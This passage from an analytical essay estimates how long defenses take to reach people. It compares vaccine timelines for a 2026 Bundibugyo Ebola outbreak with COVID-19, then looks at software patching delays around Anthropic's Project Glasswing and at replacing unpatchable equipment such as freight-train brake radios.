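| Design finished, or development funded | Design finished January 13, 2020 (day 2) | CEPI announced funding June 1 (day 15) |
| First doses made | February 7, 2020 (day 27) | About 620,000 Oxford doses by July 13 (day 57) |
| Phase 1 trial launched | March 16, 2020 (day 65) | Oxford, July 13 (day 57) |
| First person vaccinated | March 16, 2020 (day 65) | Oxford, July 24 (day 68); Moderna, August 3 (day 78) |
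| First vaccination in the trial meant to show efficacy | July 27, 2020 (day 198) | Oxford, November 30 (day 197) |
| First efficacy results | November 16, 2020 (day 310) | Expected in early 2027 (day 229 at the earliest) |
| Authorization | December 18, 2020 (day 342) | None by December 1, 2026 |
| Wide coverage in a rich country | Half of Americans fully vaccinated in early August 2021 (about day 570) | None |
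| Coverage in low-income countries | Fewer than one person in ten with a first dose at the end of 2021 (day 720) | None |

IPPS, which tracks the response, dated the declaration to May 18 in its Day 75 update. Its later update, IPPS (2026), gives May 17, but both updates put Day 100 on August 25.

The Oxford vaccine was made with the Serum Institute of India, a large vaccine manufacturer. Reuters' *Oxford begins first human trial of Bundibugyo Ebola vaccine* reported on July 13 that the institute had made about 620,000 doses within two weeks and sent 4,000 of them for the first trial. CEPI counts the two weeks from when the factory received its essential materials, so the figure excludes the work of creating them. The two weeks cover production of the drug substance, the active ingredient before it goes into vials.

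CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026) gives the date the vaccine was first used in Tumaini, a Phase 2/3 trial in Bunia, in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo. Despite the title, efficacy testing may not have begun on that date. Yeni Şafak's *Two Ebola vaccine candidates to begin phase 2 trials in DRC* reported that, according to WHO, new candidates start in the Phase 2 part of Tumaini, which measures safety and immune response, and move to efficacy testing only if they meet its criteria.

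The two efforts took almost exactly the same time to reach this stage. Moderna had American government backing and recruited in a stable country, but it started with a newly discovered virus. The Bundibugyo response dealt with a better-known virus, but it had less money and ran its trial in a region with armed conflict. The match is partly coincidence, but it suggests that neither money nor scientific preparation is enough on its own to make the wait before an efficacy trial short.

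For the exposure window, L should start when the vaccine is ordered. If CEPI's June 1 announcement counts as the order, 182 days passed before anyone in Tumaini got the Oxford vaccine. This is a lower bound on L, because the trial still has to produce a result, regulators have to accept it, and health workers have to deliver the vaccine. Blick's French-language report *Vaccin Ebola* quotes WHO's Meg Doherty as saying that officials could begin to think realistically about using the vaccines in the response only after the first results.

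### What happened while the doses waited

At least 140 days passed between the manufacture of the Oxford doses and the first injection in Tumaini, so neither design nor first manufacture can account for that time.

Part of the time went into collecting safety data. Yeni Şafak's *DRC begins trial testing Ebola jab against Bundibugyo* reports that WHO's advisers reviewed the Oxford and Moderna vaccines in the week before October 27. That was about 90 days after the first Oxford volunteer got an injection. The remaining 40 days or so covered the advisers' recommendation, approval by the Congolese regulator, and preparation for the first vaccinations.

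Faster safety data might not have helped much, because there was no efficacy trial to join until Tumaini opened with Ervebo on October 23. The data review and the trial's opening came within days of each other, so moving only one of them a month earlier would have saved little time. Planners who look for a single step that caused the delay could easily miss this.

Ervebo gives a rough measure of how long it took to set up the trial, because it was already licensed and stockpiled, so nobody had to design it or make a first batch. In May, WHO's advisers did not recommend it for the outbreak because the evidence that it would work against Bundibugyo was too weak, but they changed their position on July 31 after seeing new data. Gavi (2026), an alliance that helps poorer countries get vaccines, noted that Ervebo could go straight into a Phase 3 trial because so many people had already taken it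 safely. IPPS reported on August 25 that the first shipment had reached the country.

Tumaini began 84 days after the recommendation and at least 59 days after those doses arrived. The trial was still being planned when they arrived. CEPI wrote on August 25 that its partners were developing the protocol and forming a consortium to run the trial, and had not yet submitted the protocol to ethics committees and regulators.

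Several other things slowed the response:

- **Money.** On day 75, IPPS wrote that nobody had yet committed funds for Phase 3 trials. Lurie and Kelland, in *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough*, put CEPI's remaining need at $128 million and warned of delays to late-stage trials without it. Both work for CEPI, so they have an interest in saying so.
- **Laboratory work.** Blood samples from survivors and the chemicals for testing them already existed, but CEPI reports that cross-border agreements and transport problems delayed their use. Laboratories able to test the vaccines in animals were also scarce at first.
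- **Lost capacity.** During the 2014 Ebola epidemic, a division of the American National Institutes of Health helped design and run vaccine trials. It no longer exists, according to KBBI's *What will it take to get a vaccine for the Ebola strain* (2026).
- **Security.** WHO said that attacks on health workers discouraged people from seeking care. A ring trial depends on those workers, since they have to find each patient's contacts before anyone can vaccinate them. AP's *First vaccine designed to protect against a rare virus that causes Ebola* (2026) reported that new cases were still appearing among people whom nobody had been monitoring.
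- **Trust.** IPPS described hesitancy and mistrust as critical barriers even where doses are available. By late October, though, WHO said that residents were coming to the Tumaini site and asking to enroll.

CEPI does not say how many days each cause accounted for, so we can't tell how much time more money, for instance, would have saved. Liability may also delay later steps, because manufacturers want protection from lawsuits before they supply an experimental vaccine outside a trial. On day 75, no arrangement for that protection existed.

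Enrollment could become the next constraint. Tumaini recruited more than 140 people in its first 25 days, and WHO expected it to enroll thousands. At that rate, enrolling 3,000 people would take almost 18 months. WHO planned to add sites and mobile teams, and its forecast of results in early 2027 depends on these additions making enrollment much faster.

### Trials that started from finished protocols

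Researchers tested treatments much sooner than vaccines. PARTNERS, a trial for patients with confirmed disease, enrolled its first patient on July 2, day 46. It compares an antibody called MBP134, the antiviral drug remdesivir, both together, and ordinary care alone.

The researchers had agreed on the core protocol at a meeting in Kampala in February 2024, before they knew which virus they would face. They first used it that September in Rwanda, during an outbreak of the related Marburg virus, and were enrolling patients within three weeks. For Bundibugyo, they only had to write annexes on the virus and the two affected countries and get them approved.

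EBO-PEP tests whether a drug can prevent illness in people who have just had contact with a patient. Its researchers had also written a master protocol beforehand, and the first participant joined on July 16, day 60. UN News' *New Ebola vaccine trial launches as outbreak spreads in DR Congo* (2026) reported that WHO's Vasee Moorthy attributed the faster start of trials to protocols written before the outbreak.

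Tumaini opened 113 days after PARTNERS in the same province, so insecurity alone can't explain the difference. The missing protocol probably explains some of it. But PARTNERS recruits people already in treatment centers, while a vaccine trial has to find healthy contacts in their homes. Researchers also lacked a vaccine ready for an efficacy trial. In May, WHO recommended clinical testing of the Oxford vaccine and one other, Reuters reported, but neither had yet been through a Phase 1 trial. Ervebo could skip that stage, but WHO's advisers did not recommend it for a trial until July 31.

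Two earlier outbreaks of the Sudan species of Ebola in Uganda suggest how much time preparation can save. In 2022, the first trial doses arrived 79 days after officials declared the outbreak, according to Africa Global Village's *Ebola trial candidate vaccines arrive in Uganda in record 79 days*. The same step had taken seven months in Guinea in 2015. Even so, the outbreak ended before the trial could test whether the vaccine worked. When the same species returned in 2025, Ugandan researchers prepared an efficacy trial in four days, according to dpa-AFX's *WHO Launches Ebola Vaccine Trial In Uganda* (2025), probably because they could reuse much of the work from the earlier attempt.

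A trial that starts promptly can still take a long time to show whether a drug works, partly because good basic care saves lives and so makes the drug's effect harder to detect. PARTNERS planned for 700 to 1,000 patients but had enrolled more than 1,000 by late November, because fewer of them died than expected. About 21 percent of its patients died, compared with about 50 percent across the outbreak, according to Reuters' *Ebola Bundibugyo treatment and prevention trials could deliver results in three weeks* (2026). If a drug cuts deaths by a third, a simple two-group trial needs about 130 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect when half of the patients without the drug die, and about 460 when 21 percent do.

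The low death rate did help with recruitment. Placide Mbala, who helps lead both trials, told Reuters that people had at first heard rumors that researchers were using them as guinea pigs, but became more willing once they saw fewer coffins leaving the participating treatment centers. He hoped for results from both trials before Christmas.

### The 100 Days Mission

The 100 Days Mission, which the G7 countries endorsed in 2021, aims to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of recognizing a pandemic threat. For vaccines, the target is emergency authorization and readiness for production at scale, according to IPPS's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026). Even if this target were met, most of the mass production and delivery needed to make people immune would still lie ahead on day 100, so 100 days is not an estimate of L.

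The Bundibugyo response missed the target. On day 100, two vaccines were in Phase 1 trials and none had been authorized. IPPS argues that this is better seen as a test of existing preparations than as a failure of the response. The early stages went faster than before. Lurie and Kelland write that the first Phase 1 vaccination came 80 days after the first reported case, less than half the time it took in the 2014 West African epidemic, even though work on a vaccine for the species that caused that epidemic had already begun.

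An ordinary efficacy trial makes the target very hard to meet. While COVID-19 was spreading widely, Moderna's trial took 112 days from the first injection to the first results, which is longer than the Mission allows for the whole process.

Regulators can sometimes do without such a trial if they know a correlate of protection, which is a measurement, such as an antibody level, that predicts whether someone is protected. CEPI points out that when Moderna updated its COVID-19 vaccine for the omicron variant, regulators approved it in nine weeks. They already knew the original worked and could judge the new version largely by the antibodies it produced. Nobody had an equivalent record for a Bundibugyo vaccine, and CEPI says laboratories still could not measure immune responses to the virus quickly.

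The fifth annual implementation report, published in January 2026, less than four months before the Bundibugyo emergency, described the 100-day target as "not yet achievable in many areas". Only three vaccine candidates for the priority diseases it tracks had advanced a stage since the previous assessment, two into Phase 2 and one into Phase 3. The report also found that systems for starting a response quickly had undergone little testing.

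Research funding was falling. In the 2024 financial year, spending on countermeasures fell 18 percent for COVID-19 and 29 percent for the other priority diseases, excluding two that the assessment had just added. Spending on vaccine research fell 8 percent overall, and spending on treatment research fell 39 percent after a 63 percent drop the year before. But spending on platform technologies, which developers can adapt to many diseases, rose 21 percent.

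The American government was the largest funder for all but three of the diseases, so one country's decision can set back the whole effort. In August 2025, the government's biomedical research authority ended 22 projects on mRNA, the technology behind Moderna's vaccines. IPPS gives their listed value as $500 million. An estimate of L based on laboratories' results in 2020 may be too short if the programs behind those results have since closed.

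### Why Bundibugyo was a favorable case

Bundibugyo virus belongs to the filoviruses, a family that also includes Marburg virus and the Zaire and Sudan species of Ebola. Scientists had worked on vaccines against its relatives for more than a decade, so they already had designs to adapt, samples from survivors and some early vaccine constructs.

They could also use existing platforms. A vaccine platform is a reusable way of delivering part of a pathogen to the immune system, so developers can change the target without developing a new manufacturing process. Oxford's vaccine uses the same harmless carrier virus as its COVID-19 vaccine. The Serum Institute had recently used the platform to make doses against Rift Valley fever in 16 days.

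A third candidate, from the nonprofit IAVI, had a similar scientific background but no factory ready to make it. It used the same approach as Ervebo and, according to KBBI, was further along in testing than its rivals in early June. But CEPI did not announce an agreement with a manufacturer until July 30. On day 100, the Oxford and Moderna vaccines were in human trials, but IAVI's was not. Earlier preparation made first manufacture quick for the Oxford vaccine, but this can still be the step that holds up a vaccine without such preparation.

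A vaccine against an unfamiliar pathogen could take far longer. Developers might not know which of the pathogen's proteins to target, or whether antibodies against that protein protect people. HIV is an extreme example. Scientists identified it in 1983, and no vaccine against it has reached the market. An attacker who can choose or alter a pathogen has a reason to pick one that existing vaccine designs don't fit, so an estimate for a deliberate attack should not assume a case as easy as Bundibugyo.

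In other respects, the Bundibugyo response was harder than responding to some attacks would be. A rich country under attack would not have to wait for donors, and it could run trials in its own hospitals. A widespread epidemic would also quickly produce the cases needed for an efficacy trial. Moderna had these advantages in 2020 and still needed 342 days to get authorization.

### When billions of people need doses

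Manufacture took little time for Bundibugyo because the trials needed few doses. Rolling out a successful vaccine would use doses much faster. WHO reported 400 to 500 new infections a week in November. If health workers vaccinated 100 contacts of each patient, they would need 40,000 to 50,000 doses a week, and 620,000 doses would last 12 to 15 weeks. allAfrica (2026) reported that Gavi has agreed to buy up to 1.5 million doses of the Oxford vaccine.

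A pandemic could require thousands of times as many doses. Giving two doses to each of eight billion people would take 16 billion. Suppose all the world's factories together make 40 million doses a day, starting on the first day of the efficacy trial, which would be day 198 on Moderna's timeline. A million doses would be ready that same day, so manufacturing would add nothing to L. Making all 16 billion would take 400 days, until day 598, which is 256 days after authorization.

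This example is optimistic because the factories in it run at full speed from the start. In practice, companies first have to build or convert plants, train staff and find enough ingredients, vials and filters. Moderna shipped 807 million doses in 2021, enough to give two doses to about 5 percent of the world's population.

When vaccines are scarce, the delay also depends on how they are distributed. Rich countries reserved much of the early supply of COVID-19 vaccines through advance contracts, and poorer countries had to wait. Even after doses became plentiful in 2022, many low-income countries lacked the staff and refrigeration to deliver them quickly, and fewer people wanted them. In early 2023, less than a third of people in low-income countries had received a first dose.

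The length of L therefore depends on whom the defense has to protect. Vaccinating hospital staff and soldiers might take only a few weeks after authorization. Judging by COVID-19, vaccinating half the population of a rich country would take about 19 months from the publication of the sequence, and vaccinating half the population of the poorest countries would take more than three years.

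## Estimating how long software stays unpatched

Once programmers have written a software patch, they can copy it to a billion machines at almost no cost, so patching avoids the months of delay that mass production added for COVID-19 vaccines. But organizations often take weeks to install a patch, and some machines never get it.

### From finding a flaw to closing it

In 2026 Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a free encryption library that billions of devices use. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report on the company's search for software flaws, the model also built an exploit that would let an attacker forge the certificates websites use to prove their identity. With a forged certificate, an attacker could have run a fake bank site that looked genuine to visitors.

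A flaw like this goes through five steps before a device is safe from it:

1. **Discovery.** Someone finds the flaw.
2. **Report.** The finder confirms that the flaw is real, judges how serious it is, and tells the maintainers, the people who look after the code.
3. **Repair.** The maintainers write a patch and check that it doesn't break anything else.
4. **Release.** They publish a new version. With a library such as wolfSSL, companies that make routers or cameras then have to build the new version into their own software and release an update.
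5. **Installation.** The owner of each device installs the update, or the device does so automatically.

The wolfSSL flaw now has a patch, but a router remains just as vulnerable until someone installs the patch. An unpatched router may even be in more danger than before the patch came out, because AI can turn some patches into exploits within hours.

Suppose these steps take 100, 10, 14, 20 and 40 days, or 184 in total. If AI cuts discovery from 100 days to one, the total falls to 85 days. The other 84 days come after someone has found the flaw, so faster discovery doesn't shorten them.

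By convention, whoever finds a flaw keeps it secret for 90 days or until about 45 days after a patch comes out, whichever comes first. This gives users time to update, as long as nobody else finds the flaw or studies the patch in the meantime.

The WannaCry attack of 2017 exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched on March 14. Computers with the patch installed were safe from the attack. In April, a group called the Shadow Brokers published an exploit that the US National Security Agency had developed for the flaw. On May 12, 59 days after the patch, WannaCry began spreading between computers, encrypting files and demanding a ransom. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted about a third of NHS trusts in England, although the health service had warned them in March and April to install the patch.

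### How an exploit can come before the patch

Mandiant measures time to exploit from the day a patch comes out to the first known attack that uses the flaw. The average fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to 32 in 2021–22, five in 2023 and minus one in 2024, according to *The find-fix asymmetry* (xm4ch1ne, 2026). Kutscher gives an estimated mean of minus seven days for 2025.

The number of days from a flaw's patch to its first exploitation is negative when attackers use the flaw before a patch exists. Google Threat Intelligence Group counts only such flaws as zero-days. A mean of minus seven days does not show that attackers usually exploit flaws before a patch exists. Suppose attackers first exploit one flaw 60 days before its patch, a second 10 days after its patch and a third 29 days after. The mean is minus seven days, even though two of the three patches came out before the attacks.

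The average also leaves out flaws with no known exploitation, which are nearly all of them, so a flaw picked at random will most likely never be exploited. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* puts the share of newly disclosed flaws with confirmed exploitation at 0.8 percent in 2025, up from less than 0.1 percent in 2022.

Different collections of exploited flaws give very different results. SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google's Mandiant* reports that 70 percent of the 138 exploited flaws Mandiant analyzed for 2023 were zero-days. According to TechRadar's *Forget zero-days*, the security company Flashpoint found that fewer than 20 percent of the exploited flaws it tracked over four years were zero-days. Flashpoint's average time to exploit was 44 days, down from 745 about five years earlier. The two companies track different flaws, and Flashpoint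 counts from public disclosure while Mandiant counts from the patch.

A patch can stop later attacks even when the first attack precedes it. In 2025, at least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint before a patch existed, and three more did so afterwards, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. An organization that installed the patch at once was still exposed to the earlier groups but could keep out the later three.

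### How long organizations take to install patches

The most widely quoted patching figures come from Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*. They cover flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, as listed in a catalog kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). In 2025 organizations fully fixed 26 percent of these flaws, down from 38 percent the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. The median organization had 50 percent more of these flaws to patch.

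The 43-day figure probably covers only the flaws that organizations finished fixing, so it understates the delay. Mandiant's dwell times are also too low, because they leave out intruders nobody has found.

*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) gives a median patching time of only nine days. Abbasi works for Qualys, a security company that supplied Verizon with more than a billion patching records. The nine-day figure covers one flaw on one machine, while Verizon's 43 days run until an organization has fixed the flaw everywhere. If a company has 100 vulnerable machines, it might patch the 50th on day nine and the last on day 43. The longer figure matters more if an attacker needs only one unpatched machine to get in.

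In 2025, 35 percent of instances in the Qualys records were still open 28 days after CISA added the flaw to its catalog, up from 27 percent in 2024. About 9 percent, or 47 million instances, had no prospect of a fix in the near term.

CyberScoop reports that Verizon's patching figures cover more than 13,000 organizations. They probably leave out many of the worst cases, because an organization that never scans its machines produces no scanning records. The figures also leave out flaws that are not in CISA's catalog, and organizations may treat those as less urgent. Verizon's data end in November 2025, five months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

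Verizon suggests that patching speed may be close to a limit. Even the best organizations fix only 30 to 40 percent of instances in the first week, according to a passage quoted in runZero's *Beyond bugs*. Alex Pinto, the Verizon report's lead author, said in IT Brew's *By the numbers* that telling organizations to patch faster was no longer useful because the volume made faster patching impossible.

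Abbasi attributes the limit to people who sort the flaws, approve changes and wait for scheduled maintenance. Organizations can change all of these, so the comparison with the speed of light goes too far. His company sells tools for automating the work, which gives him an interest in this explanation, but the records do show that the workload grew. The number of instances linked to CISA's catalog rose 78 percent in a year, from about 296 million to 527 million, while the median time to fix one stayed at nine days.

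### Why the two statistics can't be subtracted

The difference between minus seven and 43 is 50 days, but this is not necessarily how long a typical organization is exposed. xm4ch1ne similarly compares Mandiant's averages with repair times of 48 to 76 days for serious flaws in web software, and concludes that attackers have had the advantage since about 2020.

The 50-day figure would be wrong even if both numbers were exact, because one is a mean and the other is a median. A few extreme cases can change a mean a lot while barely affecting a median. Rapid7, for example, measured how long flaws took to enter CISA's catalog and got a median of five days but a mean of 28.5. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* adds to the confusion by calling Verizon's 43-day median a mean.

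The result also depends on which patches an organization installs quickly. The table compares two organizations on the three flaws that attackers first exploited on days −60, 10 and 29, counting from each patch. Both organizations have a median installation time of 43 days.

| First exploited (day) | Organization A installs (day) | A's exposure (days) | Organization B installs (day) | B's exposure (days) |
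|---|---|---|---|---|
| −60 | 2 | 62 | 43 | 103 |
| 10 | 43 | 33 | 2 | 0 |
| 29 | 50 | 21 | 50 | 21 |

Median exposure is 33 days for A and 21 for B. The subtraction gives 50 days for both.

The published figures don't cover the same flaws or start from the same event. Mandiant counts from the patch's release, while Verizon counts from when an organization's scanner detects the flaw. It is better to follow the same flaws from a date when attackers were already using them. The Qualys records allow this because they track flaws on CISA's list, which includes a flaw only after someone has exploited it. After 28 days, 35 percent of instances were still exposed.

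### What changed in April 2026

On April 7, Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview while the company withheld it from the public. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. The project aimed to let defenders find and fix flaws before attackers had similar capabilities.

By May 22, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Several said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found using Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

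Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. These results are easier to follow because Anthropic publishes running totals. The May patch count comes from Shivam's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000+ vulnerabilities, flags security bottleneck*. The November numbers come from Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026), which compares Anthropic's totals with a critic's.

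| Open-source flaws of all severities | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported by the model | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Patched by the projects | 97 | 629 |

For every flaw that the projects patched between those dates, the model reported about 28 new ones.

Many news reports gave a lower number of repairs. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported 217, a count from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Cornelißen explains that 217 is the number of flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have published a patch, even if they did not reply to the report. Neither number includes repairs that partners such as Microsoft made to their own products.

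Even 629 is less than 2 percent of the model's findings. But Anthropic had reported only 5,087 flaws, in 680 projects, to maintainers, who had patched about 12 percent of them. Most of the findings had not yet got past the second of the five steps.

Critics doubt that the findings are as valuable as their number suggests. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) wrote that there was "something fishy about the data" and criticized Anthropic for withholding details. He also denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. VulnCheck counted 442 publicly cataloged flaws credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. The flaws may not have been very useful to attackers, or the patches may have arrived in time. Neither company is neutral, since VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and Anthropic sells the model.

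### Why repair is slower than discovery

A person has to check each finding before a maintainer can rely on it, and Anthropic says this review is the step that limits the pace. In May, Anthropic had confirmed 827 serious flaws that it had not yet reported. By November, outside security firms had checked 6,376 findings, about a sixth of the total, and judged 94.2 percent of them valid. That rate counts as valid both duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix.

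At the projects' request, Anthropic sent almost 5,000 reports without reviewing them first, which left the checking to the maintainers. That can be a lot of work. In May, Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, described how hours of investigation reduced five supposedly confirmed findings from Mythos Preview to one low-severity flaw. According to VulnCheck, curl rejected 19 of a later series of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and had nine left to assess. In late October, curl began accepting low- and medium-severity reports only in public, which saves effort but gives up secrecy.

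Volunteers maintain many open-source projects, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed time to design patches. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. Companies can move faster on their own code because they don't have to wait for an outsider to respond. In three weeks, customers of an Anthropic security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws using Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale.

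Careful checking can raise the share of reports that lead to repairs. Cornelißen's website runs a small AI search for flaws that checks every finding and includes evidence that maintainers can reproduce. It reported 120 flaws to 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80 percent of them. These figures are self-reported, and the projects received an average of eight reports each, which puts less pressure on maintainers than hundreds would. Still, the results suggest that maintainers will repair flaws when the reports are good and few.

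Testing and waiting for downtime add delay after a patch is released. A hospital has to make sure a patch won't stop its record system from working with its scanners, and a factory may be able to restart its computers only when production stops. If production stops once every 90 days, the factory will wait an average of 45 days to install a patch released on a random day, even if testing takes no time.

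More repairs also mean more patches to install. By May, Palo Alto Networks, which makes network security products, had issued a release with more than five times as many patches as usual, and Microsoft expected its own releases to keep growing for some time. An organization that was already falling behind in 2025 now has even more to install. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes a plan to shift the company's support from finding flaws to reporting and fixing them and getting patches installed.

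### Who benefits from finding flaws first

According to the optimistic view, AI will let defenders find and fix flaws before attackers do. An unchanging program contains a finite number of flaws, so a defender who searches hard enough could in principle find them all. Software makers can also search before release. Google used AI to find a flaw in SQLite, a common database program, and fixed it before release. Anthropic expects models like Mythos Preview to make software much safer eventually, but warns of a dangerous period while people find flaws quickly and patch them slowly.

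In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone argue that most organizations cannot benefit like this. They use the term "trailing-edge organizations" for those that depend on old software, have too few security staff and are slow to install patches. They cite a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and 40 percent used two-factor authentication.

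Murphy and Stone think such neglect may have been reasonable when skilled attackers were scarce. Suppose an attack on a small company has a 5 percent chance of earning $100,000, for an average return of $5,000. If the attack takes $10,000 of skilled labor, no rational criminal will attempt it. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the attack becomes profitable, even though the company's defenses are no worse. Murphy and Stone expect many of these organizations to spend more on security only after an attack has hurt them.

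Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, warned in *Tipping the Scales* (2025) that emerging AI capabilities could shift the balance in cyberspace toward attackers.

The evidence since then supports Murphy and Stone's account of who stays exposed. Patching slowed in 2025, even before Mythos Preview added to the workload. The clearest successes of Project Glasswing came from organizations such as Mozilla, which have security engineers and control their own code. Exploiting flaws became the most common way into a victim's network, accounting for 31 percent of the breaches Verizon studied. Attackers mostly used AI to write malware for well-known techniques, and less than 2.5 percent of cases involved rare ones. Organizations that have neglected the standard defenses are most at risk from such attacks.

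The predicted surge in AI-driven attacks has less support so far. Kutscher does not regard 2025 as the year AI directly caused breaches and attributes most successful intrusions to basic human and organizational failures. The number of exploited flaws has risen, but not necessarily because of AI. Neither Verizon's nor Mandiant's figures cover the months since April 2026.

The lead Project Glasswing gave its partners was also short compared with these delays. Within about a month of the project's launch, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could sometimes complete the simulated network attack that Mythos Preview had been the first to finish. The median organization in Verizon's data took longer than that to fix one known exploited flaw on all its machines.

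A single value of L for software would therefore be misleading. For a company that writes its own code and updates its own servers, L may be a few days. For an attack on a whole country's hospitals or water companies, the slowest organizations matter most, because an attacker can look for unpatched machines. In that case, the 9 percent of instances with no fix expected are a better guide than the nine-day median.

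## Estimating how long vulnerable equipment takes to replace

Some flaws can't be patched because they are in a part of the machine that nobody can change. The owner has to buy and install new equipment, so the fielding time L includes time for manufacturing and delivery, which software patches mostly avoid.

### Why some flaws have no patch

Most computer chips contain a little code that runs first when the power comes on. Manufacturers often make this code permanent so that attackers can't alter it, but that also prevents manufacturers from correcting it. In 2019 a researcher published a flaw in the permanent startup code of iPhones from the 4S to the X. Apple could not fix the flaw in those phones, and only models with newer chips are free of it.

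For other devices, the maker could rewrite the firmware, the software built into the device, but has no way to deliver the update. If the maker has gone out of business, the original code and the digital keys needed to approve an update may be lost.

The flaw can also be in a protocol, the set of rules by which devices exchange messages. If a protocol has no authentication, meaning no check on who sent a message, a device that follows it will carry out an impostor's commands. One manufacturer can't add the check alone, because its devices would no longer work with everyone else's.

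In January 2023, Red Balloon Security reported that more than 100 models of the Siemens S7-1500, a controller common in factories and utilities, had no reliable hardware check that their startup code was genuine. Someone with physical access could install altered code that ran before the controller's other protections. Siemens planned no fix for existing hardware. It advised owners to let only trusted staff near the controllers, and it began selling new versions with a better check.

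Equipment on the road or in a factory can sometimes be repaired, though. The Trucker's *NMFTA research finds Bendix EC80 safety recalls also address critical cybersecurity vulnerabilities* describes a truck-brake controller with flaws that attackers could exploit wirelessly. Safety recalls fixed the flaws by updating the firmware, so truck owners kept the hardware. Before estimating L, one should therefore find out whether a device can accept new firmware.

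### How long control systems stay in service

Industrial control systems are the computers and electronics that run physical processes, such as opening a valve or starting a turbine. They often stay in service for 10 to 15 years, and sometimes longer, according to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease et al., 2023) from NIST, the American standards agency. Ordinary office computers last three to five years.

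Service life gives a rough value of L for owners who replace equipment only when it wears out. If controllers last 15 years and their ages are evenly spread, owners replace one in 15 each year, and half of the vulnerable ones are still running after seven and a half years. This assumes that every new controller is free of the flaw. Replacement takes longer if the maker is still selling the old design.

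### The radio link on American freight trains

Long freight trains in the United States have a device on the last car that reports to the locomotive by radio and can apply the rear brakes. The radio protocol dates from the 1980s and has no effective authentication. An attacker could exploit this flaw (CVE-2025-1727) to send false commands that stop the train suddenly or make its brakes fail, according to CISA's advisory *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)*, first published on July 10, 2025.

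The rail industry had known about it for much longer. The chronology below follows SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio*, which relies largely on Neil Smith, one of two researchers CISA credits with the discovery. The Association of American Railroads (AAR), a trade group, maintains the protocol.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2005 | Someone reports the weakness to the AAR, as Smith learned later |
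| 2012 | Smith finds it independently while working with a government security team |
| 2016 | The Boston Review publishes an article based on his findings, and the AAR disputes it |
| 2018 | Eric Reuter finds it independently and presents it at the DEF CON hacker conference |
| 2024 | Smith submits his findings to CISA again |
| April 2025 | The AAR's choice of a new protocol becomes public |
| July 10, 2025 | CISA publishes the flaw |

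If choosing a new protocol counts as the order to respond, the decision delay C was about 20 years from the first report, or 13 years from Smith's. Smith says the AAR wanted proof from a real train, not just a laboratory. But according to TechRadar's *A ticking time bomb*, the federal railroad regulator had no dedicated test track and the AAR refused access to working sites.

Smith says the AAR's head of information security declined to act in 2024 because the devices were at the "end of life". The AAR did not respond when Cybersecurity Dive asked about Smith's account. The end-of-life argument can delay a fix indefinitely. Repairing a device seems wasteful if it will soon be obsolete, but without a replacement date, its owners keep using it.

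Software can't fix the existing radios. Siemens, one of the manufacturers, says that the flaw lies in the protocol, that no software fix is planned, and that the long-term solution is new equipment.

Ondas (2025), which helped develop the new protocol and hopes to sell equipment for it, estimated that more than 25,000 locomotives and about 45,000 rear devices need upgrades, roughly 70,000 in all. CyberInsider's *CISA warns of 12-year-old flaw that could halt trains across the US* gives a total of more than 75,000 across the United States, Canada and Mexico.

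The completion date is much less certain. Ondas expected upgrades to begin in 2026, but Smith said in posts reported by Cybersecurity Dive that the new systems would not be ready before 2027. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, also expected the rollout to start in 2027. TechRadar gives 2027 for full deployment, which is hard to believe if installation starts that year. *CISA Issues EoT, HoT Device Advisory* (Luczak), published a few days after CISA's announcement, includes a statement from the AAR that gives no date.

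Smith estimates that replacement could take five to seven years and cost $7 billion to $10 billion. Work starting in 2027 would finish between 2032 and 2034. The cost comes to at least $100,000 per device, which seems high for a radio unit, so the estimate either includes much more than equipment or is too large.

CISA had received no reports of anyone exploiting the flaw. Its acting head of cybersecurity, Chris Butera, told SecurityWeek that attackers would need access to rail lines, specialized equipment and detailed knowledge of the protocol. He thought widespread exploitation would be difficult without many people spread across the country. Smith says the equipment is cheap. Butera's objection applies more to a lone hacker than to a state with years to place agents. In Poland in 2023, false radio commands disrupted 20 trains.

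### Dividing the number of devices by the replacement rate

For equipment like this, a simple estimate of the fielding time is

L = P + N / r

Here P is the time until the first replacements are ready, N is the number of devices that need replacing, and r is the number that owners can replace each year. That rate is the smallest of the numbers that factories can make, technicians can install, and owners can take out of service in a year.

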